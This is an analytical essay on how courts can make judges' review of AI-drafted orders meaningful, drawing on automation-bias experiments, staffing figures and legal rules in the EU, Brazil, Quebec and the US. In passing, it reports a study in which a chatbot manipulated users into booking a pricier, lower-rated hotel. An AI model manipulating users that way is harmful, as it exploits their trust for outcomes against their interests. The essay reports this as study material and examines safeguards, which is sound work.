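Asking for a provisional view is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts people so that they think before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three of these with ordinary AI explanations. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Under the three forcing functions, participants had to decide before seeing its suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

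| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people who had them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing function chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw an ordinary explanation. That difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the forcing functions would have lowered overall accuracy by about four points with an AI that was wrong only 3% of the time.

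A court might reasonably accept that trade-off, because wrongly approving a draft usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. So it should not judge such a prompt by overall accuracy alone.

Users also found the forcing functions more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. These designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Judges may enjoy such work more than most people do, but perhaps not after reviewing dozens of drafts in one session.

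Later research has not consistently repeated even this partial success. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings against a chatbot that tried to manipulate people, for example into booking a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. Participants followed its advice 72% of the time without a warning, 54% with a simple warning, and 63% when they also had to write a response to the warning. The last figure was not significantly different from either of the others, but with only 30 of the 150 participants in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The paper also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) on mental health emergencies, in which forcing functions did not reduce the effect of biased AI advice.

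What a prompt asks may matter more than the fact that it interrupts the reviewer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review both an AI's plan for a writing task and the text the AI produced. One prompt asked about the plan's hidden assumptions, and another asked how the result would change if a step were different. The prompt about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task more demanding. Using both prompts brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. Participants thought the prompt about changing a step was more helpful, although it was less effective, so a court should not choose between prompts by asking judges which they prefer.

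A general question such as "Have you reviewed this order?" would probably become one more box to click. The rent claim needs a more specific question, such as "This order assumes that the rent in the lease applied throughout. Does any document suggest otherwise?" The software could write such a question for each draft, although it might miss the draft's most important assumption. The court would also have to limit the number of prompts. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites research suggesting that forcing functions can sometimes increase automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors.

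### Two drafts, or one with no result

A drafting system could prepare one order granting the landlord's request and another refusing it. The judge would have to choose, and signing either one would take the same effort. The software would also need to search the file for reasons to refuse in order to write the refusal, which would make it more likely to find the tenant's paragraph about the heating.

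The closest evidence comes from Recchia and colleagues' study of people who read an AI's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. Half of the questions concerned contract law or the law of evidence, and participants did not need legal training. Talking to the AI typically multiplied the odds they gave to its preferred answer by about three when they had read both arguments first, compared with about five when they had not.

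That caution helped when the AI was wrong, but it did not reliably improve overall accuracy (73% with the arguments and 69% without). People who had read both arguments were also worse at judging how likely their answers were to be right. A language model can produce a respectable argument for a hopeless position, so a pair of drafts may make an easy case look close. Two drafts also double the text to review. Two-outcome drafts therefore suit contested cases better than routine ones.

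Another option is a single draft that sets out the facts, the law and each side's arguments but leaves the result blank, so the judge cannot finish the order without making a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) offers some indirect support for this. In its experiment, clinicians and members of the public read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Biased recommendations from an AI influenced their choices, but the same biased AI did not sway them in this way when it only flagged a risk without recommending what to do.

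Choosing between two responses to a short summary is much simpler than deciding a case. A draft that leaves the result blank can also still be slanted. If it omits the landlord's promise from the facts, the judge will probably rule for the landlord.

### Flags for uncertain passages

Drafting systems can mark the passages to which they assign the lowest confidence, so that a judge with six minutes knows where to look. The marks are most useful if most of the software's mistakes fall in the marked passages, but a language model can assign high confidence to a false statement, and its confidence scores cannot account for a document it never received. Judges may also assume that unmarked text is safe.

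In Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's experiment, one version of the AI showed its confidence level whenever it was uncertain. People who saw this did not perform significantly better than those who saw only the explanation.

Flags about the quality of the source may be more reliable than flags about the conclusion. Text-recognition software can usually give a confidence score for each word. In the rent claim, it could use low scores to warn the judge that the tenant's handwriting on page 143 may have been misread. The warning would direct the judge to the page even if the drafting system had found no defence there. A court could test such warnings on old files by checking how many misread pages they identify and how many correctly read pages they flag.

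### Which design suits which task

To check facts against documents, a court should combine a checklist with quotations the software has found in the file. In the Los Angeles trial, AI help saved the most time on questions that required searching several pages for one fact. It saved less on the chain of ownership of a debt, which takes more reasoning, and that difference was not statistically significant. The rent claim would need a list of what a landlord must prove, with a link to the evidence for each item, and a separate list of the tenant's documents. A prompt about assumptions could follow for larger claims.

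A legal research screen needs links to the relevant passage in the full judgment. It could also show each case's outcome beside the sentence that relies on that case, which might have exposed the misreported outcomes in the New Jersey opinion. It could run a second search for authorities that support the other side. Two competing arguments would be useful on a disputed point of law, provided the judge has time to read the cases behind them.

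No citation can settle whether a witness is believable or how long a sentence should be. Software can collect what a witness said on different occasions, with page references, but the judge should record a view before seeing any suggested conclusion. A suggested sentence is particularly risky because the judge would anchor on it. Any draft produced before the judge has recorded a view should leave the finding or the length of the sentence blank. Afterwards, the judge can use the software to look for inconsistencies in the reasons, as Sir Colin Birss does with his own judgments.

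## Time, staffing and procedure inside the court

Checklists and links to evidence help only if the reviewer has time to open the file. Worledge and colleagues collected figures on debt cases in Los Angeles that give a rough idea of how long that takes.

### The hours that review needs

The court's attorneys have about four minutes for each of up to 30,000 requests a year, or 2,000 hours in total. The law students who audited past cases took 14.1 minutes a case. At that pace, 30,000 requests would take 7,050 hours. In the trial, the Default Assistant reduced review time by 25.9%. If the court saw the same reduction, the reviews would still take about 5,200 hours, 2.6 times the current total.

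| Pace of review | Minutes per case | Hours a year | Full-time attorneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court staff now | 4.0 | 2,000 | 1.1 |
| Auditors | 14.1 | 7,050 | 3.9 |
| Auditors, with the tool's time saving | 10.4 | 5,220 | 2.9 |
| Students in the trial, unaided | 5.8 | 2,880 | 1.6 |
| Students in the trial, with the tool | 4.3 | 2,140 | 1.2 |

*For 30,000 requests, with 1,800 working hours per attorney.*

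The tool would save about one attorney's working year, but the court would still need nearly two more attorneys than its present budget covers to review every request at the auditors' pace. That is a modest number for the largest trial court in the United States, although its attorneys must also work on many other kinds of cases.

These figures are based on the assumption that attorneys would work at the same speed as law students, though experience would probably make them faster. Two other assumptions are that the tool would save the same percentage of time in longer reviews, and that one careful reader is enough, although the audit used the majority view of three.

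The students in the trial worked much faster than the auditors. Their recorded times with the tool come close to what the court has available now, but at that speed they missed 14 of 89 defects. A court therefore has to decide how many missed defects it will tolerate before it can work out how many hours it needs.

### What happens to the saved time

If the tool saved the Los Angeles attorneys a quarter of the time they now spend on requests, the court would gain about 520 hours a year, which it could spend on the more difficult files. But if requests rose by 35%, to about 40,500, the extra work would use up all of those hours. Debt collection filings there have been rising since 2022, and Worledge and colleagues warn that debt buyers may use AI to file even more.

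The best evidence on what judges do with extra time comes from Israel, where two of the six court districts received additional judicial officers in 2012, reducing each civil judge's caseload by an estimated 14%. The location of court buildings determined which districts got the help, so the change was close to a random experiment. *Manna from Heaven for Judges* (Engel and Weinshall, 2020) compared 2,085 small claims from before and after the change.

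In the two districts with extra staff, judges decided 42% of claims on their merits, up from 20%, while the figure elsewhere stayed at 21%. Their average ruling grew from 1.4 pages to 2.5. Plaintiffs won everything they asked for in 26% of cases, up from 9%. A follow-up, *Judging Fast or Slow*, found that lighter caseloads particularly helped female and Arab plaintiffs.

These effects are surprisingly large for a 14% reduction, and with only six districts, something else may have contributed. Longer rulings and more wins for plaintiffs don't prove the decisions were more accurate. The share of cases that ended in default did not change significantly, so the study offers no direct evidence that judges with more time examine undefended claims more closely. It does show that judges can spend extra time on their cases when nobody asks them to decide more cases.

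Courts often buy software to decide more cases. At Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the chambers that made the most use of the Logos drafting system increased their output by about 25%. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* describes years of "fits and starts" as three US federal agencies, including the Board of Veterans' Appeals, tried to balance quantity and quality. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) reports that about 100 of the Board's staff attorneys complained to Congress in 2017 about a higher production quota, "gross mismanagement" and inadequate training, which they blamed for inaccurate decisions. Output later reached 85,000 cases a year, up from a historical level of about 50,000, and the Board still reported 94% accuracy. Staff have an interest in lower quotas, but the accuracy figure is weak evidence against their complaint because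 the Board's reviewers left out many errors.

Deadlines can have a similar effect. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite research by Petkun on the "six-month list", which US federal trial courts use to encourage faster decisions. The list sped up decisions but probably made them worse.

### More filings from people without lawyers

New filings can also absorb the saved time. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party rose from a long-term average of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. By the second quarter of 2025, docket entries from the first 180 days of these cases were 158% above the average before capable AI tools appeared. An AI detector flagged 18% of the complaints sampled from early 2026, compared with 1% of those from 2023.

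Shah and Levy acknowledge that they cannot prove AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings by people without lawyers began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, and suggests that household debt and weaker federal enforcement may explain much of the growth. It also questions whether the detector is reliable on legal text. These objections are fair, but the response's claim that the self-represented share reached 14% after the 2008 financial crisis is doubtful, because *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that the share in 89 federal districts stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022.

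Courts have to handle these cases whatever the cause. The figures in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* imply that total filings in those districts grew by only about 4% between 2019 and 2025, as self-represented cases rose by 62% and cases with lawyers fell by 3%. The workload probably grew more than that, because judges have to read self-represented parties' filings generously and often explain the procedure to them.

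AI may also make each filing take longer to check. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) estimated that 13.9% of recent complaints not written on a standard form showed signs of AI drafting. These complaints were more likely to be dismissed than others, but they also contained more citations, which someone at the court still has to check.

A court can protect review time by setting a maximum number of cases per reviewer before it introduces the AI software. It would raise the limit only if tests showed that reviewers still caught as many errors. Requiring judges to keep each case open for a minimum time is less promising. De Figueiredo and colleagues warn that a timer could delay the decision without making anyone read more.

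### Controls before an order takes effect

A court's rules should state who reads what before the judge signs. In the rent claim, the research attorney could compare the draft with the whole file and list everything the tenant filed. The judge would read the draft, the landlord's claim and the tenant's answer. Someone who did not produce the draft would check the citations and compare the names, dates and sums with the file.

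Software can prevent an unreviewed draft from reaching the docket. When the judge approves an order, the software would store a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the exact text. The docket would accept only a document with the same fingerprint, so an order changed by even one word would go back to the judge. This would have stopped the early drafts in Mississippi and New Jersey if those drafts reached the docket before review, as both judges said. It would not stop a faulty order that the judge had approved.

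Neither judge's letter describes a block of this kind. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he receives it. His staff also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach the copies to the final draft. This should expose invented precedents, since there would be no case to print, but not the false plaintiffs in his original order.

Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing. He also wrote that he had strengthened his chambers' several levels of review, but did not explain how. Both judges tell their clerks to verify the results of citation-checking software, because the software now includes AI.

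Written rules are especially important for temporary staff. Judge Allison Goddard, who uses AI for some first drafts of orders, has written guidelines for her chambers. She told Bloomberg Government (*Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*) that student assistants who learned to write with AI may arrive "thinking that's fine".

### A second reader

If two people work independently and each catches 70% of errors, together they will catch 91%, because both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses this example but cautions that people who share a task are rarely independent. They may try less hard because someone else is also checking, which psychologists call social loafing.

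Some errors are also hard for any reader to catch. Suppose a fifth of the errors are omissions that nobody could notice from the draft alone. Two people who read only the draft, and who each catch 70% of all errors, would together catch about 79%. A third person reading only the draft could not raise the total above 80%, but having one of the readers start from the case file could.

Cymek tested second readers by asking people to search images for rare targets. Second readers kept up their effort when they could not see the first reader's marks. When they could, they spent significantly less time searching than the first reader, but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both cases, pairs did better than people working alone, so a second reader can be useful even if they are not completely independent.

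Cymek also cites an experiment closer to legal work, in which people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already checked. When the first checker was highly reliable, the second spent less time and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first checker was less reliable.

A reliable machine can have a similar effect. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find defects on images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were complete in the first three rounds, but five defects were unmarked in the fourth. Students who saw the marks found an average of 3.3 of the five, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and took their time, so a log of reading time and pages opened might not have revealed the problem.

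Courts could reserve second readers for orders that take away someone's home, liberty or children. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest panels of magistrates for high-impact warrants, such as those that let police enter without knocking. The second reader should read the case file first and see the draft only after noting the main issues. This would take more than six hours for a file as long as the one in the rent claim, so a court could not do it for every case.

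### When the judge relies on a research attorney

The Los Angeles court is considering having law clerks review default requests in debt cases. If the clerks used an AI tool, the judge would be reviewing a clerk's review of the software's recommendation. The clerk might assume that the judge will catch anything serious, while the judge assumes that the clerk has compared the recommendation with the file. Their two signatures would then suggest that the recommendation had been checked twice when neither of them had checked it.

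The difference in rank can make this worse. Cymek cites interviews with health workers about double-checking medicine doses, which found that people may defer to authority and neglect the check when short of time. A research attorney may likewise hesitate to question a result the judge seems to favour. LAist reports that the AI policies of the Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only for documents written entirely with generative AI, so an AI draft that someone has edited may reach the judge without a label.

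Giving the attorney and the judge different tasks would reduce the overlap. The attorney could be responsible for comparing the draft with the file, and the judge for reading each side's main document and deciding whether the reasons support the result. The court would record who did which check, because social loafing is more likely when nobody can identify each person's contribution.

The attorney could also give the judge a short note listing the documents they read, the errors they corrected and any remaining doubts. The corrections would remind the judge that the software makes mistakes, which are no longer visible in a clean draft. The document-checking experiment suggests that this might keep the judge more alert, but the judge would still need to read the tenant's answer.

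### Random review, rotation and training

De Figueiredo and colleagues propose that one judge occasionally review all of another's warrant decisions over an hour. Judges could also discuss past decisions with police, prosecutors and defence lawyers. The proposal draws on tax audit research, which found that the threat of an outside check can change how much effort people make.

Results at the Board of Veterans' Appeals were less encouraging. Ho and colleagues found that the Board's random checks did not reduce appeals or reversals, and a later GAO audit found that the Board had not fully assessed the causes of common errors. Courts should therefore trace each error to its source. If a search missed page 143, for example, both the judge who signed and the staff who manage the software need to know.

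Courts could also show judges how long their own reviews take. Judges who spoke to de Figueiredo and colleagues were "genuinely shocked" that warrant reviews ever lasted less than a minute. The researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate the time they spend reviewing warrants.

Rotating which attorney works with which judge is a more speculative remedy. It might stop them from trusting each other's checks too readily, but frequent changes would waste expertise, and de Figueiredo and colleagues suggest the opposite approach of creating specialist reviewers. A court could keep its specialists and rotate only the people who do the random checks.

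Training should include practice on faulty cases. In the Los Angeles trial, a research attorney who specialises in default judgments helped design the 80-minute session, which used real examples of acceptable and unacceptable claims. Courts could create similar exercises from closed files and include some drafts that omit an important document.

### Which cases to allow

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described its interim guidance on AI in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The guidance encourages federal courts to consider defining which tasks staff may use approved tools for, and recommends extreme caution with new legal questions.

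If courts allow AI in civil cases but keep it out of criminal ones, it will still be used in routine cases where people can lose their homes or part of their wages, and where often nobody appears for the defendant to point out an error. Courts may be tempted to make this distinction anyway. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, told CalMatters that AI was better suited to routine, repetitive work because people's liberty is at stake in criminal cases.

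A more useful test would be whether anyone outside the court would notice a mistake, and whether the court could undo the harm. By that test, a contract dispute between two companies with lawyers may be a safer place to start using AI than an undefended rent claim.

### Conditions for a pilot

Before a pilot begins, a court should decide how it will judge the tool. Once staff depend on it, they may be reluctant to give it up, and the supplier will want to keep the contract. In Los Angeles, court executive David Slayton said that Learned Hand's software would stay in the civil division "until the court leadership is comfortable". Jason Galkin, his counterpart in Riverside, said the main question was whether the tool helped staff. Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, had suggested that Riverside begin with one common motion and "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes". Software could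 satisfy both executives without anyone knowing whether reviewers catch its errors.

The Los Angeles court has already taken part in a better process for evaluating the Default Assistant. Its judges and attorneys helped define in advance what would count as an error. The researchers then measured past performance, tested reviewers with and without the tool, and published the results.

A pilot agreement could require the same steps and set a minimum detection rate for each type of error. If the minimum for omissions were 80%, reviewers would need to find about 88 of 100 seeded omissions before the court could be reasonably confident that they met it. The agreement should also limit false alarms and review time, and name the judges who will decide whether to expand the pilot.

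The court should have the right to publish the results without the supplier's approval. It should also keep the drafts and review logs, and repeat the tests after any major change to the software. This matters for a product like Learned Hand's, which relies on language models from three other companies.

The agreement should state when the court would suspend the tool, such as after a serious error reaches the docket or if reviewers detect errors at a lower rate with it than they did without it. The court also needs enough trained staff to do the work during a suspension. If it has cut research attorney posts because of the software, it may have to keep using the tool even when the conditions for suspension are met.

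## What the law requires of the reviewing judge, and how it is enforced

A court that adopted a drafting system without ever testing its reviewers would probably break no law. Existing rules ban certain uses of AI, require judges to review its output, require software that makes review possible, or require courts to record or disclose their use of AI. Many countries impose several of these duties, but a judge can often comply with all of them without doing a review that would catch a serious error.

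### Bans on certain uses

Quebec's courts recommend the strictest limits. Their joint guidelines of August 31, 2026, *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, advise judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or writing any part of the reasons for a decision. Judges may consider using it for secondary tasks, such as putting in date order the facts they have already identified. They may also ask it for a descriptive summary of a document, but only the judge may decide which facts are relevant.

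A judge who followed this advice would never receive the finished order in the rent claim. But describing a long file is hard to separate from selecting from it, because any summary of 200 pages leaves something out. Even a summary meant only to describe the file could omit page 143.

The guidelines have less force than some of their wording suggests. The courts' press release, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), calls them recommendations, and they include no penalties, although they say that AI "must not be used" to formulate reasons, as translated in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). They are also addressed to judges, although staff often do the drafting. When Canadian Lawyer surveyed courts across Canada, only three had rules on how law clerks could use generative AI.

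A broad ban can also rule out some of the safer uses. The Quebec guidelines advise against giving an AI tool a draft judgment, even to correct the language, partly because the courts have no secure tool of their own. This advice would rule out Sir Colin Birss's practice of asking software to check a finished judgment.

Brazil's ban is much narrower. Resolution 615, adopted by the CNJ in March 2025, allows AI drafting but prohibits systems that do not permit human review or that make the user absolutely dependent on the proposed result, with no possibility of changing it. Almost any drafting system would pass, because a judge can edit or reject a draft. The ban does not seem to cover a judge who could reject drafts but signs every one out of habit.

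The resolution also prohibits basing judicial decisions on software that predicts reoffending from people's characteristics or behaviour. Brazilian judges therefore probably could not rely on risk scores like those used in Wisconsin and Virginia.

### Duties to review the output

Under Resolution 615, a judge may not let a commercial AI tool decide a case without the judge's own "guidance, interpretation, verification and review". The judge stays fully responsible for the decision and the information in it. Clicking "approve" would not satisfy the duty to review, but the resolution does not specify how much of the file a judge must read.

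US federal judges have only advisory guidance on using AI. The Administrative Office's interim guidance warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI and recommends independently verifying all AI output. California's binding rule covers court staff, and it covers judges only for work other than deciding cases. Courts that allow generative AI must have a policy requiring these users to take reasonable steps to check its output. A separate standard for deciding cases is worded as what judges "should" do.

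Quebec's guidelines describe verification in more detail. Depending on the task, the judge should check the AI output against their own notes, the recording, the transcript, the source document or the original decision. This should expose a false statement in a summary but is less likely to expose an omission.

In Judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered whether a judge had properly used ChatGPT while ruling on an autistic child's access to health care. The judge had asked the chatbot questions and included them, with the answers, in the ruling. The court found no breach of due process because the judge had reached a reasoned decision before consulting the chatbot. It held that AI cannot replace a judge's own reasoning, and set out principles that include verifying AI output and being open about its use.

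The order of events was decisive in that case. A judge who starts with a finished draft could not make the same defence and would have to show another way that they had examined the case.

### Duties to make review possible

The European Union also regulates the software through its AI Act, which places extra duties on the "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III. These include systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, and apply the law to particular facts. *Recital 61* (2024), which explains this part of the Act, adds that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity".

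A system on the list can escape the high-risk duties if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, or prepares for an assessment. The European Commission has published examples of how this applies to courts:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts judgments, including small claims and undisputed payment orders | Yes |
| Finds relevant precedents and suggests how they apply to the facts | Yes |
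| Sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | No |
| Sorts claims and recommends whether they are admissible | Yes, even if staff review the recommendation |
| Compares a judge's own draft with the file and lists facts it does not address | No, if it does not suggest answers |

*The examples are guidance, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.*

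The software that drafted the order in the rent claim would be high-risk. The triage system is harder to classify. Labelling the case as a tenancy dispute would be exempt, but labelling it undefended may not be, because that arguably involves a legal assessment of the tenant's answer. A European version of Victor would probably be high-risk too, because its matches affect admissibility.

As the last row of the table shows, courts face fewer duties under the Act if the judge writes first and the software then looks for gaps. This gives courts a reason to choose a design that makes omissions easier to find.

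For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make effective human oversight possible. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since a warning did not stop professionals from following a discriminatory AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

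Courts that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A litigant could argue that support includes enough time to read the file, but the Act does not mention time. It requires a second person to verify a result only for biometric identification, such as matching a face to a name.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, with a grace period for some systems already on the market. The amendment leaves Article 14 unchanged but softens a separate duty on training, so that organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need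 not guarantee a particular level.

Brazil also requires the software to support review. Under the CNJ's resolution, users must be able to examine the generated text and the data and method used to produce it, and judges must be able to change any output. High-risk systems also need an impact assessment, regular audits and a record of how much human supervision contributed to their results.

These extra duties may not apply to most drafting systems. The resolution treats software that produces supporting text for rulings as low-risk, provided that the judge supervises the work and finalises the document based on their own instructions. Software that reaches conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk. If a judge signs drafts without reading them, a low-risk system is in practice doing the work of a high-risk one. But the court normally classifies a system before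 full use begins, so it has to assume that judges will review drafts properly. A national committee can later reclassify a system as high-risk.

### When a human decision is only nominal

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to courts. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Separate rules cover criminal cases.

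A signature does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. EU data protection authorities advise that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the rent claim, a judge who saw only the draft would not have considered all the relevant data.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank that formally decides on the loan "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman whose loan application the bank then refused, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost every consumer loan application.

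A litigant could cite a high approval rate as evidence that judges draw strongly on a drafting system, but careful judges who receive good drafts would also approve most of them. The SCHUFA judgment did not set a percentage or explain how to distinguish dependence from independent agreement. It also concerned a lender, so it is uncertain how far it extends to judges.

Enforcement is difficult too. Data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. *Article 74.8* of the EU's AI Act requires each country to have a data protection authority or a similar independent body supervise AI used in justice. That body must not interfere with judges' independence, so it may find it easier to inspect the software than to ask how a judge used it.

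### Recording and disclosing the use of AI

In Brazil, when a judge uses generative AI to help write a ruling, the court's internal system must record this automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The judge may choose whether to mention it in the ruling. Courts must tell the public in general terms how they use AI, but the parties may never learn that it helped draft the decision in their case.

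California requires much less. Its rule, which sets the minimum that the Los Angeles and Riverside courts follow, requires disclosure only when a document is written entirely by AI. Changing one sentence, or even just the title as a Harris County judge did, may be enough to avoid disclosure. Most of the state's superior courts now have an AI policy, according to LAist, although only about a dozen of the 51 that answered CalMatters' requests reported using AI tools from large suppliers.

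The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use high-risk systems to help make decisions about them. It also gives anyone significantly affected by such a decision a right to an explanation of the AI's role. Colombia's Constitutional Court wants judges to make clear how and where they used AI.

Supporters of disclosure argue that parties need to know what to check. A lawyer who knows that software wrote the account of the evidence can compare that account with the file while there is still time to object. In the Colombian case, the court could assess ChatGPT's contribution because the judge had included the conversation in the ruling. Secrecy can also damage trust if people later discover the use of AI, especially through an invented citation.

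Opponents of requiring judges to label their use of AI point out that judges do not usually reveal which paragraphs a law clerk drafted or which database they searched. Losing parties might challenge sound rulings because of the label, which would take up time that judges could spend on review. If the rule covered every spelling correction, almost every ruling would soon carry the label. In many countries, judges must also keep their deliberations confidential, and some might hide their use of AI to avoid criticism.

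Both sides have a point, but clerks differ from software in that a judge can ask a clerk what they left out and why. A label such as "prepared with AI" would give the tenant almost no useful information. A short statement that software had drafted the order from the lease and bank statements would show that the tenant's answer was not among the sources. If the court sent this statement with a provisional ruling, before the order took effect, the tenant would also have a chance to object.

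### How a litigant could prove that review was nominal

A party who suspects that a judge signed an AI draft without reading it will usually have to prove that the decision was wrong, because that is the main question on appeal and appeal courts often accept text that someone else wrote.

In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticised trial judges who adopt one side's proposed findings word for word. But it held that such findings are still the court's own, and that an appeal court can overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. The trial judge had announced a provisional decision before asking the winning side to draft the findings, and had let the other side respond to the draft. Parties normally have no chance to respond to an AI draft, which is a good reason not to give findings adopted from one the same protection automatically.

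The Supreme Court was more troubled in *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), a death penalty case from Georgia. The state's lawyers had drafted the judge's order at his private request, and it described evidence from a witness who did not exist. The Court sent the case back to a lower court to reconsider whether the judge's findings deserved the usual deference. An invented witness in an AI draft could raise similar doubts about a judge's findings.

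In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), Canada's Supreme Court considered a medical negligence ruling in which the judge had taken 321 of the 368 paragraphs from the claimants' written argument, mostly word for word. The court held that copying alone does not invalidate a ruling. The challenger has to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues independently. This judge had rejected some of the claimants' important arguments, which suggested independent thought.

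A party met a similar burden in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court case about an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties had chosen from an agreed list. A care home wanted about C$1.2 million for places it had kept available. The arbitrator rejected the claim as too late, citing an article, three court rulings and an earlier arbitration award. The article could not be found, and neither the rulings nor the award existed as cited.

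These were the only authorities supporting the arbitrator's own legal reasoning. The Quebec Superior Court had no expert evidence about AI, but concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated the decision and abandoned the duty to review the result. It annulled the award, although it found that rejecting the claim for lateness would not have been contrary to public policy. The parties had a right to a decision by the person they had chosen, even if someone else might have reached the same result.

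When it set the award aside, the court stated that using AI as a drafting tool would not always justify annulment, particularly if the use was minor. It added that an ordinary appeal might end differently, because an appeal court could uphold a correct decision despite the faulty procedure. The ruling is therefore narrower than some commentary suggests. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026), for example, says that the court set the award aside because AI had helped to write the reasons.

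Invented authorities are unusually good evidence of rubber-stamping because almost any check would have exposed them. Without an invented citation to point to, the tenant in the rent claim would have to argue on appeal that the order ignores the defence on page 143. The tenant could make that argument without mentioning AI, but an appeal court may presume that the judge read the whole file and found the defence unconvincing.

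The tenant could not normally question the judge about it either. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned a government minister about how thoroughly he had studied the record and how far he had relied on his staff. The Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned about this, just as a judge could not be. The rule protects judges from harassment by losing parties and lets them deliberate freely, but it also excludes the most direct evidence of whether a review took place.

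Software logs could fill part of this gap. A log showing that nobody opened the tenant's answer would be much stronger evidence than the text of the order. Resolution 615 requires Brazilian courts to record AI use, but for audits rather than for litigants. The bar association, prosecutors and some other bodies can see the impact assessments of high-risk systems, and can request an audit if there are signs that a system has violated fundamental rights. A litigant would probably need help from one of these bodies to make use of the records.

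Disciplinary bodies can investigate a judge's conduct without deciding whether the ruling was correct, as Spain's judicial council did over the ruling drafted with ChatGPT. US federal law allows complaints to be dismissed if they directly concern the merits of a decision, so a complainant would have to focus on how the judge worked. In Brazil, the national AI committee monitors compliance "without a disciplinary character", though it can refer problems to the competent authority. *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2026) notes that the CNJ can separately hear complaints against judges.

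An appeals court can also send the case to a different judge, as the Fifth Circuit did in a Mississippi case. All these remedies depend on someone discovering the problem, and disciplining a judge does not by itself change the result for the party who lost.

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad tools

Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The policies restricted fully automated decisions, stressed that people could override the software, or required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies may do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool, and the reviewer takes the blame when the tool fails.

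Court rules give some support to this concern. Quebec's guidelines state that "no error can be attributed to the tool used". This gives judges a good reason to check what they sign, and they have the power to reject a draft. But a judge with six minutes for each case did not choose the software, the caseload or the size of the file. If an inquiry examines only the judge's conduct, it may overlook the officials who did.

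Green would shift the main duty from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a public body would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Without evidence that reviewers could catch the tool's errors, the body could not rely on reviewers as a safeguard.

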